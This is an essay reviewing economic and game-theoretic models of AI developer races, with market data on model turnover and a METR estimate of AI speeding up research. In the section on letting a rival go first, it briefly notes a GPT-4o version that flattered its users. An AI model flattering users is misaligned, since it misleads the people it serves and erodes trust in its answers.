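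### Safety as something to sell

Some customers of AI companies pay for safety because a model's mistakes harm them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of competing travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with travellers. If the chatbot gives someone wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency can train the model further on its own data, or pay the company that supplies the model to make it safer.

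In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies an AI model to several competing firms. The provider first decides how much to invest in safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms decide how much safety training to add and how much to sell. A firm's cost per sale is *c* + *d*/*N*^β, where *c* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *d* is the size of the accident penalty, *N* is the amount of safety data, and β measures how quickly accidents fall as data increases. If β is 1, doubling the data halves the cost of accidents.

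Competing firms invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, partly by taking sales from its rivals. The sales it takes from rivals are a gain to the firm but not to the industry. Competing laboratories in Loury's model overspend on research for the same reason, but the extra spending by these firms makes their products safer.

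The size of the effect depends on the number of firms, *m*, and on how similar their products are, which Tsoy measures with γ, between 0 and 1. Tsoy's equations imply that a given cost saving is worth (2 + γ(*m* − 2))/(2 − γ) times as much to a competing firm as to the industry. With six firms and γ at 0.75, the ratio is 4, and if β is 1, each firm uses twice as much safety data as would maximise industry profit.

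Adding competitors can still make products less safe. In a market of fixed size, each of six firms sells less than each of two would, so it gains less from preventing accidents. With the same γ and β, going from two firms to six reduces the safety data behind each firm's product by about a quarter, as long as the firms still add data of their own. Rivalry makes firms invest more than they would if they coordinated to maximise joint profit, but it also leaves each with less profit to invest.

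The provider's safety work helps every customer at once, but in Tsoy's main model the provider pays none of the accident costs and earns money only from fees. When it makes the model safer, it captures part of the benefit through a higher fee, and the customer keeps the rest. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription. Suppose also that its data is only partly relevant to each firm's work, so it must collect four times as much data to make the data twice as useful. It then invests only a quarter of what would maximise industry profit. The customers would gain by jointly paying for more safety work, but each negotiates alone.

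If customers do their own safety training, they make up for what the provider leaves undone, so effort is wasted on duplicated work but users are no less safe. If customers rely entirely on the provider, its underinvestment can make users less safe.

The model supports the claim that competition can reward safety, but it provides little evidence about haste. In the model, safety costs money but takes no time, and the main analysis has only one provider, so no rival developer can release first. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks, which are the hardest for a market to price.

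A travel agency that handles 5,000 conversations a month can easily tell a chatbot that errs once in 100 conversations from one that errs once in 1,000, because it will see about 50 mistakes a month instead of 5. Suppose instead that one model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance. After ten years there is about a 99% chance that neither has caused one, and a buyer has learned almost nothing about which is safer. Independent tests already show large differences between developers' models, but mostly in faults common enough to measure.

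Even a well-informed buyer may not care about harm to other people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI-generated intimate images of people who did not consent, and notes that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

### The pace of adopters

Another argument against seeing AI deployment as a race is that the companies using AI, more than those building it, determine how quickly it has effects. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) separates invention, the development of new AI methods, from innovation, the development of products that use them. Narayanan's slides of the same title give language models as an example of the first and an AI code editor as an example of the second. Adoption and diffusion, the spread of such products through the economy, come later and have their own limits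 on speed. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic and social effects to take decades, however quickly the models improve.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) have since restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but think that human and organisational change will limit how quickly they have effects. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They do not think these limits are permanent, and want to find out whether drug testing could become faster.

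If they are right, many developers gain little by rushing. Suppose a hospital needs two years to choose an AI system, check it and train its staff. A model that comes out six weeks earlier saves at most 6% of that time, and the hospital may find faults that the developer missed. But the six weeks could decide who gets the contract if the hospital is about to choose a supplier. Some users also move much faster than hospitals. Programmers and criminals, for example, can try a new model on the day it comes out.

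AI developers can adopt a new model faster than anyone else, because they can use it in their own research before anyone outside the company has seen it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes this gap in its model, where a firm's internal capabilities become visible, and bring in profits and risk, only after a deployment lag. Slow adoption by customers delays the revenue from an advance, but it does not stop the firm from using that advance to build the next one.

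The most serious objection to the view that leads are short is that the leader's model could speed up its AI research and help it build a still better model, a process called recursive self-improvement. Arbel and Tokson reply that a lasting advantage would require exponential growth. They expect diminishing returns instead, because each further gain takes far more computing power than the last, and chips and electricity are limited. They also think rivals would soon catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves.

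How much a lead matters depends on how capability grows. Suppose one developer is three months ahead, with a capability of 2 against its rival's 1. If each adds 1 every three months, the score after a year is 6 against 5, and the lead hardly matters. If each doubles every three months, the score is 32 against 16. Exponential growth therefore preserves the leader's relative advantage, but the rival is still only three months behind and could still catch up. For that delay to lengthen, the leader would need something more, such as extra revenue to buy chips that its rival cannot afford.

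AI already speeds up research at leading developers, so the dispute is about how far this will go. Kapoor and colleagues take recursive self-improvement seriously but see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. That is evidence against full automation in the near term, but a developer could gain a lead with much less than full automation, such as a model that helps its staff run experiments twice as fast. It will not gain that lead if its rivals have equally useful models, because they will all speed up together.

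## The case that racing depends on what rivals expect

If AI companies are in an assurance game, each hurries only because it expects its rivals to hurry, so what people say and believe about a race can help cause one.

### Talk of a race

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh considered the dangers of describing AI development as a race and the dangers of an actual race, such as cutting corners on safety. They also looked for other descriptions that might encourage collaboration. In slides put online by the Future of Life Institute (2019), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, ÓhÉigeartaigh raised the possibility of a different kind of race once AGI seemed imminent, especially if people believed there was no room for many winners. His list of things people could work on straight away began with rhetoric.

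In the two-firm assurance game, a firm rushes once it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to rush. A speech that raises the firm's estimate from 30% to 40% would therefore make it rush, even if its product, customers and costs stayed the same.

Some of the people who describe AI as a race may gain from one. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing to China back to 2017, when the Chinese government announced its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded with a sponsored magazine article that ranked the contest with the space race. In 2019, *Killer Apps*, from CNAS, another Washington think tank, warned that the idea of an AI arms race was creating significant new risks.

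None of this shows that race talk has changed a release date or a safety budget. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the talk partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers, so racing may cause the rhetoric as well as result from it. The atomic bomb is a clearer case of a government acting on a belief about a rival. In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe note that the United States pursued the bomb partly because it feared that Nazi Germany was developing one. The project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their first bomb that July.

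### Would they stop if the others stopped?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, took a question about whether he would support a pause if all his competitors were certain to join it. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take these answers to suggest that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do the same. The answers are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because a firm in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer everyone to pause. Once its rivals had paused, however, it would keep racing, while a firm in an assurance game would pause too.

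*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, argues that which game the rivals are playing depends on how dangerous the AI is. It credits Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, with arguing in several earlier posts that the supposed arms race may be a game other than the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two sides could each build superintelligent AI, which would far surpass people. The payoff is 10 for winning, −10 for losing, and −90 for each side in a catastrophe. If neither builds it, both get 0. If both build it, each has an even chance of winning.

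With a 5% chance of catastrophe, a side that builds while the other pauses expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. That is more than the 0 it would get from a joint pause, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With a 20% chance, building alone yields 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so each side would rather pause if the other does. But if the other side builds, building yields −18 and pausing yields −26, so building is better. This is an assurance game, which the essay calls a stag hunt. The game changes from one type to the other at a 10% chance of catastrophe, where the expected gain from winning equals the expected loss from catastrophe.

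The penalty for losing does not affect that 10%, since a side that builds while its rival pauses cannot lose, but it does affect how much the two sides must trust each other. With a penalty of 10 and a 20% chance of catastrophe, pausing is the better choice as long as the other side is less than 56% likely to build. With a penalty of 20, that limit falls to 45%.

Nobody knows the numbers that determine which game real developers are in. The survey medians that Gan cites, 5% to 10%, would make this example a prisoner's dilemma or a borderline case. A commenter on the essay adds that a decision-maker might see superintelligence as the difference between dying of old age and living almost forever. Someone who values winning as much as they fear catastrophe would build alone at any risk below 50%. But the essay assumes that only the winner's AI can cause the catastrophe. If the loser's could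 too, a second builder would add to the danger, and at a high enough risk each side would pause whatever the other did.

### Two firms, two periods and an imperfect test

Choi and colleagues study product releases, where the stakes can be smaller and more than one firm can profit. In their model, two firms each have a product that is unsafe with probability λ. A firm can release its product in the first period, or spend that period on beta testing and decide in the second whether to release it. A safe product earns, say, 100 per period if it is the only one on the market. An unsafe product causes an accident in the period it is released, and the firm then pays its legal liability and withdraws the product.

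Beta testing catches an unsafe product with probability β and never flags a safe one as unsafe. The risks of the two products may be correlated, because AI developers build their systems in similar ways and can end up with the same faults. If both firms release in the same period, they split the market and any liability equally. If one firm releases first and its product proves safe, that firm keeps a share *k* of the market, greater than half, after the other enters.

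If an early release made money on average in its first period, both firms would release immediately, and that would also maximise their joint profit. So the model is mainly about products whose early release loses money on average in that period. The expected loss, *E*, is λ × liability − (1 − λ) × 100.

Suppose first that the test is perfect. A firm that waits will learn everything it needs to know, so the only reason to release early is to win a larger market share later. That matters only if both products are safe, since an unsafe rival cannot compete in the second period. The gain from pre-emption is therefore *G* = 100 × δ × *s* × (*k* − ½), where *s* is the chance that both products are safe and δ is how much the second period counts relative to the first. Releasing early instead of waiting changes a firm's profit by *G* − *E* if its rival waits, and by *G* − *E*/2 if its rival also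 releases early, because they then share the first-period loss.

If there is a 55% chance that the products are unsafe, the liability is 100, both periods have equal weight and the risks are perfectly correlated, then *E* is 55 − 45, or 10. The chance that both products are safe is 45%, so *G* is 45 × (*k* − ½).

| *k* | *G* | Both wait | One releases early | Both release early | Stable outcome |
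|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.5 | 22.5 each | Early firm 26, other 9 | 17.5 each | Both release early |
| 65% | 6.75 | 22.5 each | Early firm 19.25, other 15.75 | 17.5 each | Both wait, or both release early |
| 55% | 2.25 | 22.5 each | Early firm 14.75, other 20.25 | 17.5 each | Both wait |

In all three cases, the firms would do best if both waited. When the first firm keeps 80% of the market, each releases early whatever the other does, which is a race to the bottom. When it keeps 65%, a firm releases early only if it thinks its rival is at least about two-thirds likely to do so. Choi and colleagues call the bad outcome here a race driven by FOMO, the fear of missing out. At 70%, a firm will release early if it thinks there is just a one-in-five chance that its rival will.

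Correlated risks make racing more likely. If the risks in the first row were independent, the chance that both products are safe would fall from 45% to 20%, and *G* would fall from 13.5 to about 6. Both firms could then wait, if each expected the other to wait. A firm with a safe product would need a head start less, because its rival would often have to withdraw.

The fear of missing out depends heavily on the assumption that firms split the liability. That assumption is reasonable when the harm grows with the number of users, as with bad medical advice. It is less reasonable when a single user could do the damage, for example by using a model to design a pathogen. If each firm faced the full liability of 100 when both released early, each would lose 10 instead of earning 17.5, and neither would follow a rival's early release in any of the three cases.

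### Letting a rival go first

In practice, tests miss some faults, so a firm may learn things from a rival's release that its own tests would not reveal. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, for instance, its competitors could learn from it without releasing a similar model themselves.

This can make firms too patient for their own good. Suppose the risks are still perfectly correlated, but the chance that the products are unsafe rises to 60%, the test catches only 75% of unsafe products, and *k* is 55%. If both firms release early, they earn 10 each. If only one does, it earns 2, while the other sees whether the product is safe and earns 18. Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and earn about 7 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma in reverse, since both would earn more if both released early.

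Choi and colleagues find that the distortion changes as the risk rises. With the liability still at 100 and *k* at 80%, a race to the bottom is possible when the chance that a product is unsafe is between 50% and about 62%, depending on the accuracy of the test and the correlation between the risks. Between about 62% and about 73%, there may be too little early release, because the prize is less likely and watching a rival is more valuable. Above 73%, neither firm releases early, and their joint profit would be no higher if one did. These thresholds are so high only because the liability equals one period's profit. If an accident cost 19 times as much as a safe product earns in a period, early release would start to lose money at a risk of 5%.

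Those ranges assume that when two outcomes are stable, the firms settle on the one that is better for them. Without that assumption, races driven by fear of missing out are possible under many more conditions, including some in which the firms would otherwise be too slow.

"Too slow" here means slower than is best for the firms' profits. If an accident would do great harm to outsiders and both periods count equally, society is better off when neither firm releases early, so free-riding on a rival's experiment can protect the public. More accurate testing makes waiting more attractive in itself, but it weakens this protection because a firm with a good test has less to learn from its rival. Once the test is informative enough that a firm would ignore its rival's results, an early release by the rival always makes the firm more inclined to release early too.

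### Keeping to a slower pace

In Choi and colleagues' model, each firm decides only once whether to release early, without seeing the other's choice. Real developers make such decisions every few months, so they can reward a rival's restraint or retaliate against a breach. In September 2026 Amodei called for companies to "pace the frontier" by slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. The heads of several rival companies soon expressed support. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* examines when profit-seeking firms could slow down in this way without a government forcing them to.

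In their model, safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the firms' maximum, and there is no danger until the leading firm gets ahead of it. In an invented example, a firm's own progress at full speed adds 20% a year to its profit, and its rival's progress at full speed takes away 10%. Safety research can keep up with a firm moving at half speed, and once the leading firm gets ahead of it, there is a constant yearly risk of disaster.

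If both firms slow to half speed, each loses 10% of growth from its own progress but avoids 5% of damage from its rival's progress. The net loss is 5% a year, so a joint slowdown is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses the full 10%. Both firms therefore race if the risk is below 5%. Between 5% and 10%, racing and pacing are both stable. Above 10%, constant racing is no longer stable, because a firm would gain by holding back for a while even if its rival never did. Faster safety research reduces the loss from slowing down. If it could keep up with 80% of full speed, the two limits would be 2% and 4%.

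In the middle range, the firms can sustain the slower pace if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks it. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races. A firm that is ahead may also hold back until the other catches up, and then the two continue together. But if capabilities are already too far ahead of safety research, the leader keeps racing, because waiting would sacrifice too much growth and not remove the danger soon enough.

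The firms also have to notice a breach, which is harder when a rival can hide a new model until deployment. In the invented example, a firm that secretly returns to full speed gains half a month of progress on its rival for every month the breach stays hidden. If it stays hidden for six months, the firm is three months ahead before the rival can respond, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which pacing survives. With a discount rate of 15% a year, this limit is about ten weeks if the annual risk of disaster is 5.1%, about a year at 5.5% and eight years at 8%. If the risk is 10% or more, pacing can survive any lag. Secrecy therefore does most harm when the danger is only just large enough to make a joint slowdown worthwhile.

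The formula may understate the problem, because it leaves out what a hidden model can do before deployment. Such a model could speed up its developer's research, or cause a disaster before any rival knew that the slowdown had ended.

### Trust and the speed of news

*Racing to Ruin* uses a harsher version of the problem. A firm that stops can never start again, and danger comes only from advancing, so disaster can no longer happen once both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both stop in time, because the first to stop knows that the other will follow. If firms learn of each other's stopping slowly enough, neither may ever stop, and disaster is then certain. In one of the paper's examples, this becomes possible when a firm takes more than 15 periods on average to learn that its rival has stopped.

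Fudenberg and Koh then add the possibility that a rival would never stop, whatever it saw. In this case, faster news does not always help. If two firms plan to stop on the same date, each is tempted to carry on until it confirms that the other has stopped. Waiting for confirmation is dangerous when news is slow, but faster news reduces that danger, and if both firms wait, neither stops.

In their example, racing carries a 63% chance of disaster in each period, which is so dangerous that firms need only a little trust to stop. Suppose each firm thinks the other is about 8% likely to be the kind that would stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 periods on average, the firms can still stop together, though they may also race. If it takes between 0.6 and 2.3 periods, they always race. If it takes less than 0.6 periods, it makes sense for a firm to stop first and rely on its rival to notice.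 But if the 8% estimate were instead below about 5%, even instant news would not be enough.

These results imply that transparency is valuable but not sufficient. A small improvement in monitoring could undermine an agreement that depends on everyone stopping at the same time. That risk should be lower in practice if firms can restart after a pause, because a firm that stops when the others don't would lose some time but keep its place in the industry.

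### What rivals would need to see

AI companies can see each other's releases the same day. If one releases early, a rival with a finished model can release it within days, so the first may gain very little. A joint delay before release should therefore be easier to sustain than a joint limit on research, which is mostly hidden. But rivals cannot tell from a release date how much testing came before it. To them, a developer that cuts a ten-week safety test to four weeks looks much like one that finished its model six weeks sooner.

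To keep an agreement on safety, rivals would need to know what tests each company has run and how capable its unreleased models are. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, could work within a company and reveal its internal progress before deployment. The evaluators would have to report often enough for rivals to react, and rivals would have to believe them.

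Trust is also harder to maintain among many firms. Suppose a developer has five rivals, each 90% likely to wait, and an early release by any one of them would harm the developer as much as in the two-firm assurance game. If the rivals decide independently, there is a 41% chance that at least one will rush. That is above the one-third threshold at which the developer would rush too, even though it would wait if it faced any one of these rivals alone.

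Public promises such as the ones in September may do little to change this. In the assurance game, a firm that rushes earns 45 if its rival waits but only 40 if its rival rushes too. A firm that secretly planned to rush would therefore want its rival to expect a joint delay, and would make the same promise as an honest firm. A promise is more convincing if breaking it would hurt the company, for instance because the company has given an outside body the power to delay its releases.

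### Beliefs and the prize

Companies may race because they expect their rivals to race, or because they want the prize for getting ahead. In both cases, they would hurry when their rivals hurry and say that they have no choice. Their behavior would differ only when they became confident that their rivals would wait. A company driven by expectations would then slow down, while one driven by the prize would take the chance to get ahead. Developers have rarely had grounds for such confidence, so experiments that control what people believe about their rivals are useful.

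Reassurance cannot end a race driven by the prize, but it may still be needed to end one driven by expectations, even after the prize has shrunk. In the release example, suppose the first firm's share falls from 80% to 65% after both firms have become used to releasing early. Both would now prefer a joint delay, but each keeps releasing early because it expects the other to do so. To stop, they need a reason to change their expectations at the same time, or the share must fall further, to below about 61%.

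The developers in Gan's model would break a voluntary agreement, partly because each chooses the share of compute it devotes to research only once, for the whole takeoff period, and so cannot retaliate against a rival. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can respond as soon as they see a breach. Real developers are somewhere in between, since they can postpone a release in a day but may order chips and power years ahead.

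Expectations also matter only when the prize for moving first is neither too small nor too large. In the release example, they decide the outcome when the first firm to release would keep between about 61% and 72% of the market. Below that range both firms wait, and above it both release early, whatever each expects the other to do.

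## How much an AI developer gains by being first

The models of racing assume that moving first brings a prize, but only evidence from real markets can show how big it is. A developer that releases early benefits while its rivals have nothing as good to sell, and may keep benefiting after they catch up if some of the new customers stay.

The gain from being first depends heavily on customer loyalty. Suppose a firm skips a safety test, gets a six-week head start and attracts customers who bring in a profit of 1 a week. If they all leave once the rival releases its model, the gain from leading, *a*, is 6. That is less than the cost of rushing, *L*, which was 10 in the two-firm example, so the firm is better off running the test. If a fifth of the customers stay for another two years, they add about 21, and *a* rises to 27. Rushing would be profitable even if only 4% stayed that long.

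### How fast the leaders change

The best evidence on turnover comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where app developers can reach hundreds of models through one connection and pay by the token. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) tracks daily use on OpenRouter through 2025. It also draws on records of how individual firms used AI models on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, up to June of that year.

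The most popular model on OpenRouter typically held that position for only a few months. In December 2025 the top ten models accounted for about 60% of use. The same ten had about 30% in September, and none of them was on the market in February. Developers' shares changed almost as quickly. Anthropic's peaked at 50% early in the year, but Google overtook it and reached just over 40% by midyear. In late August xAI, which makes the Grok models, took a large share from both.

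Technical leads used to last longer. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each topped the benchmark index that Demirer and colleagues use for roughly a year, but the top place has changed hands more often since about April 2024. It was still changing hands in late 2026. On October 23, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability from the research group Epoch AI. Less than three weeks later, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record.

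A developer that falls behind does not necessarily lose customers at once. Demirer and colleagues compared use in the 20 days before and after several major releases. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, and use of rivals' models barely changed. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 appeared to bring in new use instead of taking it from competitors, though Grok's success was partly due to price, because xAI made it free to users of a popular coding app. If these cases are typical, the loss from trailing, *b*, is small in the first few weeks. But the method can't separate the effect of a release from that of other events at the same time, and it would miss a slow loss. Developers' shares did shift over the year, so some of the loss probably came later.

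### Most customers don't buy the best model

A developer gains less from having the best model if most customers are content with a weaker one. In December 2025 the best model available scored above 0.7 on the benchmark index, but about 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter went through models that scored 0.6 or less. The median was 0.44. Programmers used the strongest models, which averaged 0.51, while people who wanted translations used models that averaged 0.32.

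Programmers switched to new models fastest. Their favourite changed from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7, and then to Claude 4 and 4.5, immediately after each release. Marketing users had not yet switched to the latest version of the model they liked best. An early release should therefore win the most business among programmers, but they are likely to leave quickly for the next one.

Falling prices shorten the time in which a developer can charge extra for a new capability. In a 2026 version of their study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the lowest price of a model as good as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, and that open-weight models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones. Prices have kept falling since. Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI's researchers found the price of a given level of performance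 is falling faster for AI than it did for any earlier transformative technology.

Cheaper open-weight models have not displaced proprietary ones. Their share of tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then fell back to 25% by December. Many customers evidently pay for something that benchmarks don't measure, perhaps privacy, support or a name they trust. A developer whose customers stay when a rival charges a tenth of the price has less reason to fear releasing a few weeks late.

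### What a marketplace can and cannot show

OpenRouter is designed to make switching easy, so turnover there is probably close to the fastest in the industry. Its users are disproportionately young companies that build apps, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent use. OpenRouter also measures use in tokens, not money, so a cheap model that handles a lot of text can seem to contribute more to its developer's income than it does.

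Even there, customers respond only weakly to price differences. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, and Demirer and colleagues estimate that a host that charges 1% less handles only about 1.1% more tokens. Part of that increase may come from OpenRouter's own software, which chooses a host for customers who don't want to.

These data mostly exclude consumers and large contracts. Someone who has used ChatGPT for two years has saved conversations and settled habits. A bank may need months of legal and security checks before it can use a new supplier, and may then sign a contract lasting years. The OpenRouter data show that a lead fades within months when switching is easy, but not how long it would last among these customers.

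The Azure records cover more established firms. In any given month, more than half used only one model, although the share that used several rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Most firms that used several still relied on one model for more than 90% of their use. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mainly trying out alternatives.

This concentration does not necessarily mean that firms are locked in, since a firm can rely completely on one model and still replace it regularly. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the share of Azure firms using the previously popular models dropped immediately. This shows that firms readily change models, but not whether they would change developers, because nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's. A firm that moved its work to Claude would have disappeared from the Azure records.

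When a customer buys mostly from one supplier, its choice of supplier matters more to developers. If a firm gives 95% of its business to the supplier it chooses, a developer that is a week too late for that decision loses nearly all of the firm's business until the firm next reconsiders.

### What a lead of months is worth

Open-weight models limit how long closed developers can charge for something nobody else offers. Raschka measured how far several of them lagged behind the closed frontier on the day they were released. The lag was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. By December 3, the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days, but only because 29 days had passed since its release.

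Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the cybersecurity skills of closed models from six to seven months earlier. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The private results are probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. A six-week safety test would use up nearly half of a 93-day lead but only about 15% of a nine-month one.

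During those months, only closed developers sell whatever the newest models can do. The newsletter Interconnects describes the result as perpetual catch-up, in which the cost of a task collapses once an open model can handle it, but by then the best closed models can do more valuable tasks. This lead protects closed developers as a group more than any one of them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are often within weeks of one another, so a customer who won't wait for OpenAI's next model may be able to buy from one of the other two instead of using an open-weight model.

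### What could make a lead last

In *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), the management scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery identified three sources of advantage for firms that move early: technological leadership, control of scarce assets and buyers' switching costs. AI developers could benefit from all three.

User data could give a developer a lasting technical lead. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could pull ahead by training their models directly on users' feedback. Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, think user data has stopped driving progress. Even if it does help, six extra weeks add only about 6% to the data of a company that has collected it at a steady rate for two years. But for a new kind of product, such as an agent that does a job nobody has given to AI before, those six weeks could supply all the data there is.

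The work involved in switching models varies widely. Willison tried Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day it appeared with a single command, because Moonshot's service accepts requests in OpenAI's format. A company that has written instructions for one model, tested them on thousands of cases and trained its staff has more to redo. Some OpenRouter customers kept using Claude 3.7 Sonnet after Claude 4 Sonnet came out at nearly the same price, so they either disliked switching or preferred something about the old model.

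Rapid progress can discourage switching. Suppose a customer spends $10,000 a month on AI, a rival offers an equally good model at half the price, and moving would cost $30,000. The move would pay for itself in six months. But if the customer expects its present supplier to match the offer within three months, moving would save only $15,000, so it stays. In such cases a short lead wins few of a rival's existing customers, and is worth more with customers who have not yet chosen a supplier.

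Revenue can also turn into a lasting advantage, because it pays for the chips that train the next model. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes this as a flywheel. But a later entrant can catch up quickly if its revenue grows faster. By Todd's figures, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. A company growing tenfold a year would catch up with a rival that had ten times its revenue and was growing 3.5-fold in a little over two years.

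Such growth makes any delay look expensive. If a company's revenue were growing tenfold a year, setting its whole business back six weeks would leave revenue 23% lower at every later date. A late model rarely does that much damage, because the company goes on selling its existing ones, but executives who fear such a loss have a strong reason to hurry.

An early stock of chips quickly loses its value. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, roughly three-fifths of all capacity is less than a year old, so a developer's ability to raise money this year matters more than what it bought three years ago. Being based in the United States is a longer-lasting advantage, but a developer does not gain it by releasing early. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States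 and about 10% to China.

### What happened to earlier pioneers

Research on older industries seemed for years to show that pioneers, the first companies to sell a new kind of product, kept large market shares for decades. Much of this research relied on a database of established businesses whose managers reported whether the business had been a pioneer.

Those studies suffered from survivorship bias, the error of judging a group by its surviving members. Suppose ten companies each pioneer a product. Five fail, and the other five each hold 20% of their market. A researcher who studies only the surviving companies finds that pioneers average 20%, but the average for all ten is 10%. Managers' memories add to the problem, because a successful company can easily come to think of itself as the first. Chux, for example, sold disposable nappies decades before Pampers, which many people believe was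 the first brand.

The marketing scholars Peter Golder and Gerard Tellis tried to avoid both errors in *Pioneer Advantage* (1993). They used publications from the time to reconstruct the history of about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed, that pioneers' average market share was 10%, and that a pioneer still led in only 11% of categories. The companies that led during each market's early growth did much better, and on average they had entered 13 years after the pioneer. The comparison somewhat favors these early leaders, since a company had to have already succeeded to count as one.

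Lieberman and Montgomery had already explained why followers might do well. A follower can copy the pioneer's research, sell to buyers whom the pioneer has taught to want the product, and wait to see which technology works. Pioneers can also be slow to adapt when technology or customers' tastes change. Citing today's successful AI companies as proof that being early is an advantage risks the same bias, because it leaves out the early companies that failed.

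Golder and Tellis's study is only a rough guide to AI releases. It examined the creation of new markets, where pioneers had years without competitors, while AI developers decide whether to release one model in a long series a few weeks earlier. The study does undermine the general belief that whoever comes first will win.

### The prize in today's market

For a routine new model, the gain from leading looks modest. Rivals match the model within weeks or months, most use goes to weaker models, and customers who switch to it easily can easily switch again. A developer would therefore usually have little reason to skip a test when the cost of rushing is substantial. But nobody has measured the gain from leading (*L*) for a typical release, so it is unknown whether the cost of rushing (*a*) is above or below it.

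The gain from being first is probably much larger when many customers are about to make a choice they will not revisit for years. The chance to become a hospital system's supplier, or to release the first good product in a new category, could justify a race even if most model updates do not. OpenRouter data would reveal little about such cases, which are the ones where a few loyal customers can make rushing worthwhile.

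### If a lead speeds up research

All this changes if a better model helps its developer build the next one faster. The strongest evidence that this has begun is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which staff from the nonprofit METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

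*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) gives METR's central estimate as a 1.9-fold speed-up in Anthropic's model improvement, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR thinks that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it over the next year.

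The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier for AI than open-ended research. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers, which suggests that it believes rivals could copy some of what it has learned.

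In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI is helping Anthropic's researchers. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, AI has to multiply researchers' labour by the square of two to three, or four to nine. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra raises the estimate to roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally estimate the multiplier at about 12.

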